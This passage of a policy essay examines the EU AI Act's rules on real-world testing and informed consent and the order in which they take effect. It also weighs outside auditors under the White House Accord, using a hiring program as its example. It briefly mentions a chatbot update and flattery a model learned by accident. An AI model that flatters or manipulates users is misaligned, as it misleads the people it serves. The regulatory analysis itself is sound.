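Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, shows how the conditions now read. Suppose a company in Lyon wants to try a program that ranks job applicants:

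1. It writes a testing plan that sets out the aims, methods, participants, duration and monitoring, and submits it to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products for safety.
2. The authority has 30 days to answer. If it doesn't, the company can treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an actual decision.
3. The company registers the test and gets informed consent from the applicants.
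4. Qualified people oversee the test. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the program's recommendations, so it couldn't let the program reject someone permanently.
5. The test can last up to six months. The company can extend it by another six if it first notifies the authority and explains why.

Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can ask the company to delete their personal data immediately and permanently. Leaving doesn't undo what the company has already done. The company must report serious incidents, and must pause or end the test if it can't deal with the problem at once. It is also liable for damage under ordinary liability laws.

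An American researcher would recognize most of this, but the reviewer is a market surveillance authority. Its independence from the company is a clear advantage over DETOUR's boards. But it usually judges whether products meet technical requirements, and it may know less than an ethics committee about whether job applicants feel free to refuse. Approval by silence is also risky, because an overworked regulator would let the most complicated plans through along with the simple ones. Article 60 preserves any ethics review that other laws require but doesn't add one.

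Article 61 of the Act sets the consent rules (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 61*). The company must tell participants the test's nature and aims, how long they will take part, their right to refuse or withdraw, and how to ask the company to reverse or disregard the system's output. It must also date and document their consent and give each of them a copy. A preset toggle in a pop-up would probably not meet this standard.

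The article requires the company to describe "possible inconvenience" but, unlike the US rules, doesn't mention risks. This omission is strange because a faulty medical device can seriously harm someone. On the other hand, there is no general waiver of consent for harmless tests. The only exception is for law enforcement, when asking for consent would make the test impossible. Even then, the test must not negatively affect participants, and the authorities must delete participants' data afterward.

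The 2026 regulation also added Article 60a, which lets each EU country decide whether to allow real-world tests of Section B products under a national framework. The company and the authority must agree on a plan, and most of Article 60's protections carry over, including consent and the time limit, but not the requirement that outputs be reversible. This is probably because some actions, such as a self-driving car's turn, can't be undone, but it means that people who take part in tests of some of the most dangerous machines lose a safeguard. It is also unclear whether a pedestrian crossing in front of the car would count as a participant whose consent the company needs.

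### Rules for testing before rules for selling

The testing provisions became applicable in August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The main duties for finished products apply later because the 2026 regulation postponed them. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the delay as 16 months for the uses in Annex III and 12 months for the products in Annex I.

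| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Articles 60 and 61, on tests and consent | August 2, 2026 |
| Article 60a, on tests of cars, aircraft and similar products | August 2, 2026, in countries that adopt a framework |
| Main duties for high-risk uses in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| Main duties for AI in Annex I products | August 2, 2028 |

This order gives companies an incentive to skip the trial. Until December 2027, the company in Lyon could probably launch its hiring program without meeting the act's main requirements for high-risk systems. If it ran a trial under Article 60 first, it would need an approved plan and every applicant's consent. Privacy and discrimination laws, among others, would still apply to the launch.

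A company that launches early may also avoid the high-risk duties for much longer. Those duties will apply to systems already on the market only if the systems later undergo "significant changes in their designs". It's unclear how this would work for a program that keeps learning, because each update might be tiny even if the version running in 2029 had little in common with the one launched in 2026. A regulator could reasonably compare the current version with the original instead of with last week's, but the act doesn't specify which comparison to make.

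### Do the consent duties end at launch?

If Article 61 covers only trials before sale, it doesn't protect people during live learning, which happens afterward. The text mostly supports this reading. Article 60 allows testing "at any time before the placing on the market", and the act treats a real-world test as temporary and separate from a launch. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* also describes these tests as taking place before a system reaches the market.

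One likely exception is when a company makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which must then be assessed again. If the company tested the modified version on real people before that assessment, it would arguably be testing a system not yet on the market, and Article 61 would apply again.

But under the act, a change isn't a substantial modification if the company planned for it in the original assessment, and Article 43 confirms this for systems that continue to learn. A company can describe in advance how its system will learn, have that description assessed once, and then let the system learn from the public for years without asking for consent. This is much like the FDA's predetermined change control plan, which doesn't require consent either.

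So the reading is largely correct. Suppose 2,000 applicants take part in the Lyon company's trial and 200,000 go through the finished program in its first year. If the program learns from all of them, Article 61 will have required the company to get consent from about 1% of them.

Companies have other duties for high-risk systems that keep learning. Article 15 requires them to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased output becomes part of the data it learns from. Article 72 requires them to monitor how the system performs after launch, and the Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. Companies must also report serious incidents and design their systems so that people can oversee them. Privacy law still applies to these systems.

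The hiring program shows why Article 15 matters. Suppose it recommends 30 of every 100 applicants from one university and 10 of every 100 from another, though both groups are equally good. Recruiters see only the recommended applicants and interview half of them, so 15 people from the first university get an interview and 5 from the second. If the program learns from interviews, it will rate applicants from the first university as three times as promising. The recruiters treated everyone they saw alike, but the new data appears to confirm the program's original mistake.

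One way to break the loop is to show recruiters a few randomly chosen applicants, whatever their score, and learn from how those applicants do. This fix is sensible, but it is also an experiment on job applicants, some of whom would lose a place on the shortlist by chance. The company would need their consent to run the test before launch. After launch, Article 61 wouldn't require consent, and Article 15 might even encourage the test.

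These articles wouldn't cover most of the products in the earlier cases, because a general chatbot or coding assistant usually isn't a high-risk system. OpenAI, for example, wouldn't have needed a testing plan or anyone's consent under them to run its April 2025 test in Europe. The act does ban AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques in ways likely to cause significant harm, even in low-risk products. The ban takes into account a technique's effect as well as its aim, which is an improvement on DETOUR's definition of research. But flattery that a model learned by accident may not count as "purposefully" manipulative.

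The 2026 regulation made the European Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. ChatGPT is one such system. The office can order a company to give it access to a system and explain how it works, so it could learn a great deal about how OpenAI tests new versions. It can also fine companies that break the act, but it could not punish OpenAI for failing to get consent that the act doesn't require.

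### Auditors under the White House Accord

Several AI companies have accepted a different kind of outside check under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

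It isn't yet clear whether the auditors will look at experiments on users. "Internal controls" could include how a company approves its A/B tests, or cover only protection against cyberattacks, theft of model weights and other large-scale dangers. The January standards may settle this. Until then, there is no guarantee that an auditor will ask how many people were in a test or whether any of them were suicidal.

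Auditors have some advantages over a review board. A board sees only the studies people submit, while an auditor with access to the company's records could look for tests that never went to review. If a company ran 5,000 tests in a year and 1% of them wrongly skipped review, an auditor who checked 50 at random would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. Checking 300 would raise the chance to about 95%. An auditor can also keep working after a product launches, when the EU's consent rules no longer help.

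Auditors usually check whether a company followed its own rules, often afterward, while a review board decides beforehand whether a test is fair to the people in it. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI mostly followed its normal process before the April 2025 update, and the process itself was the problem. An auditor who only checked for compliance might have found nothing wrong.

The standards could fix this by requiring someone outside the product team to approve the plan before a company tests a change to how its chatbot handles distress, health questions or conversations with teenagers. The auditor would later check that this had happened. Because the companies will choose and pay their own auditors, the standards would also need to protect an auditor who reports bad news. The standards would help Cursor's users more than Koko's, because SpaceX signed the Accord and small mental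 health services did not.
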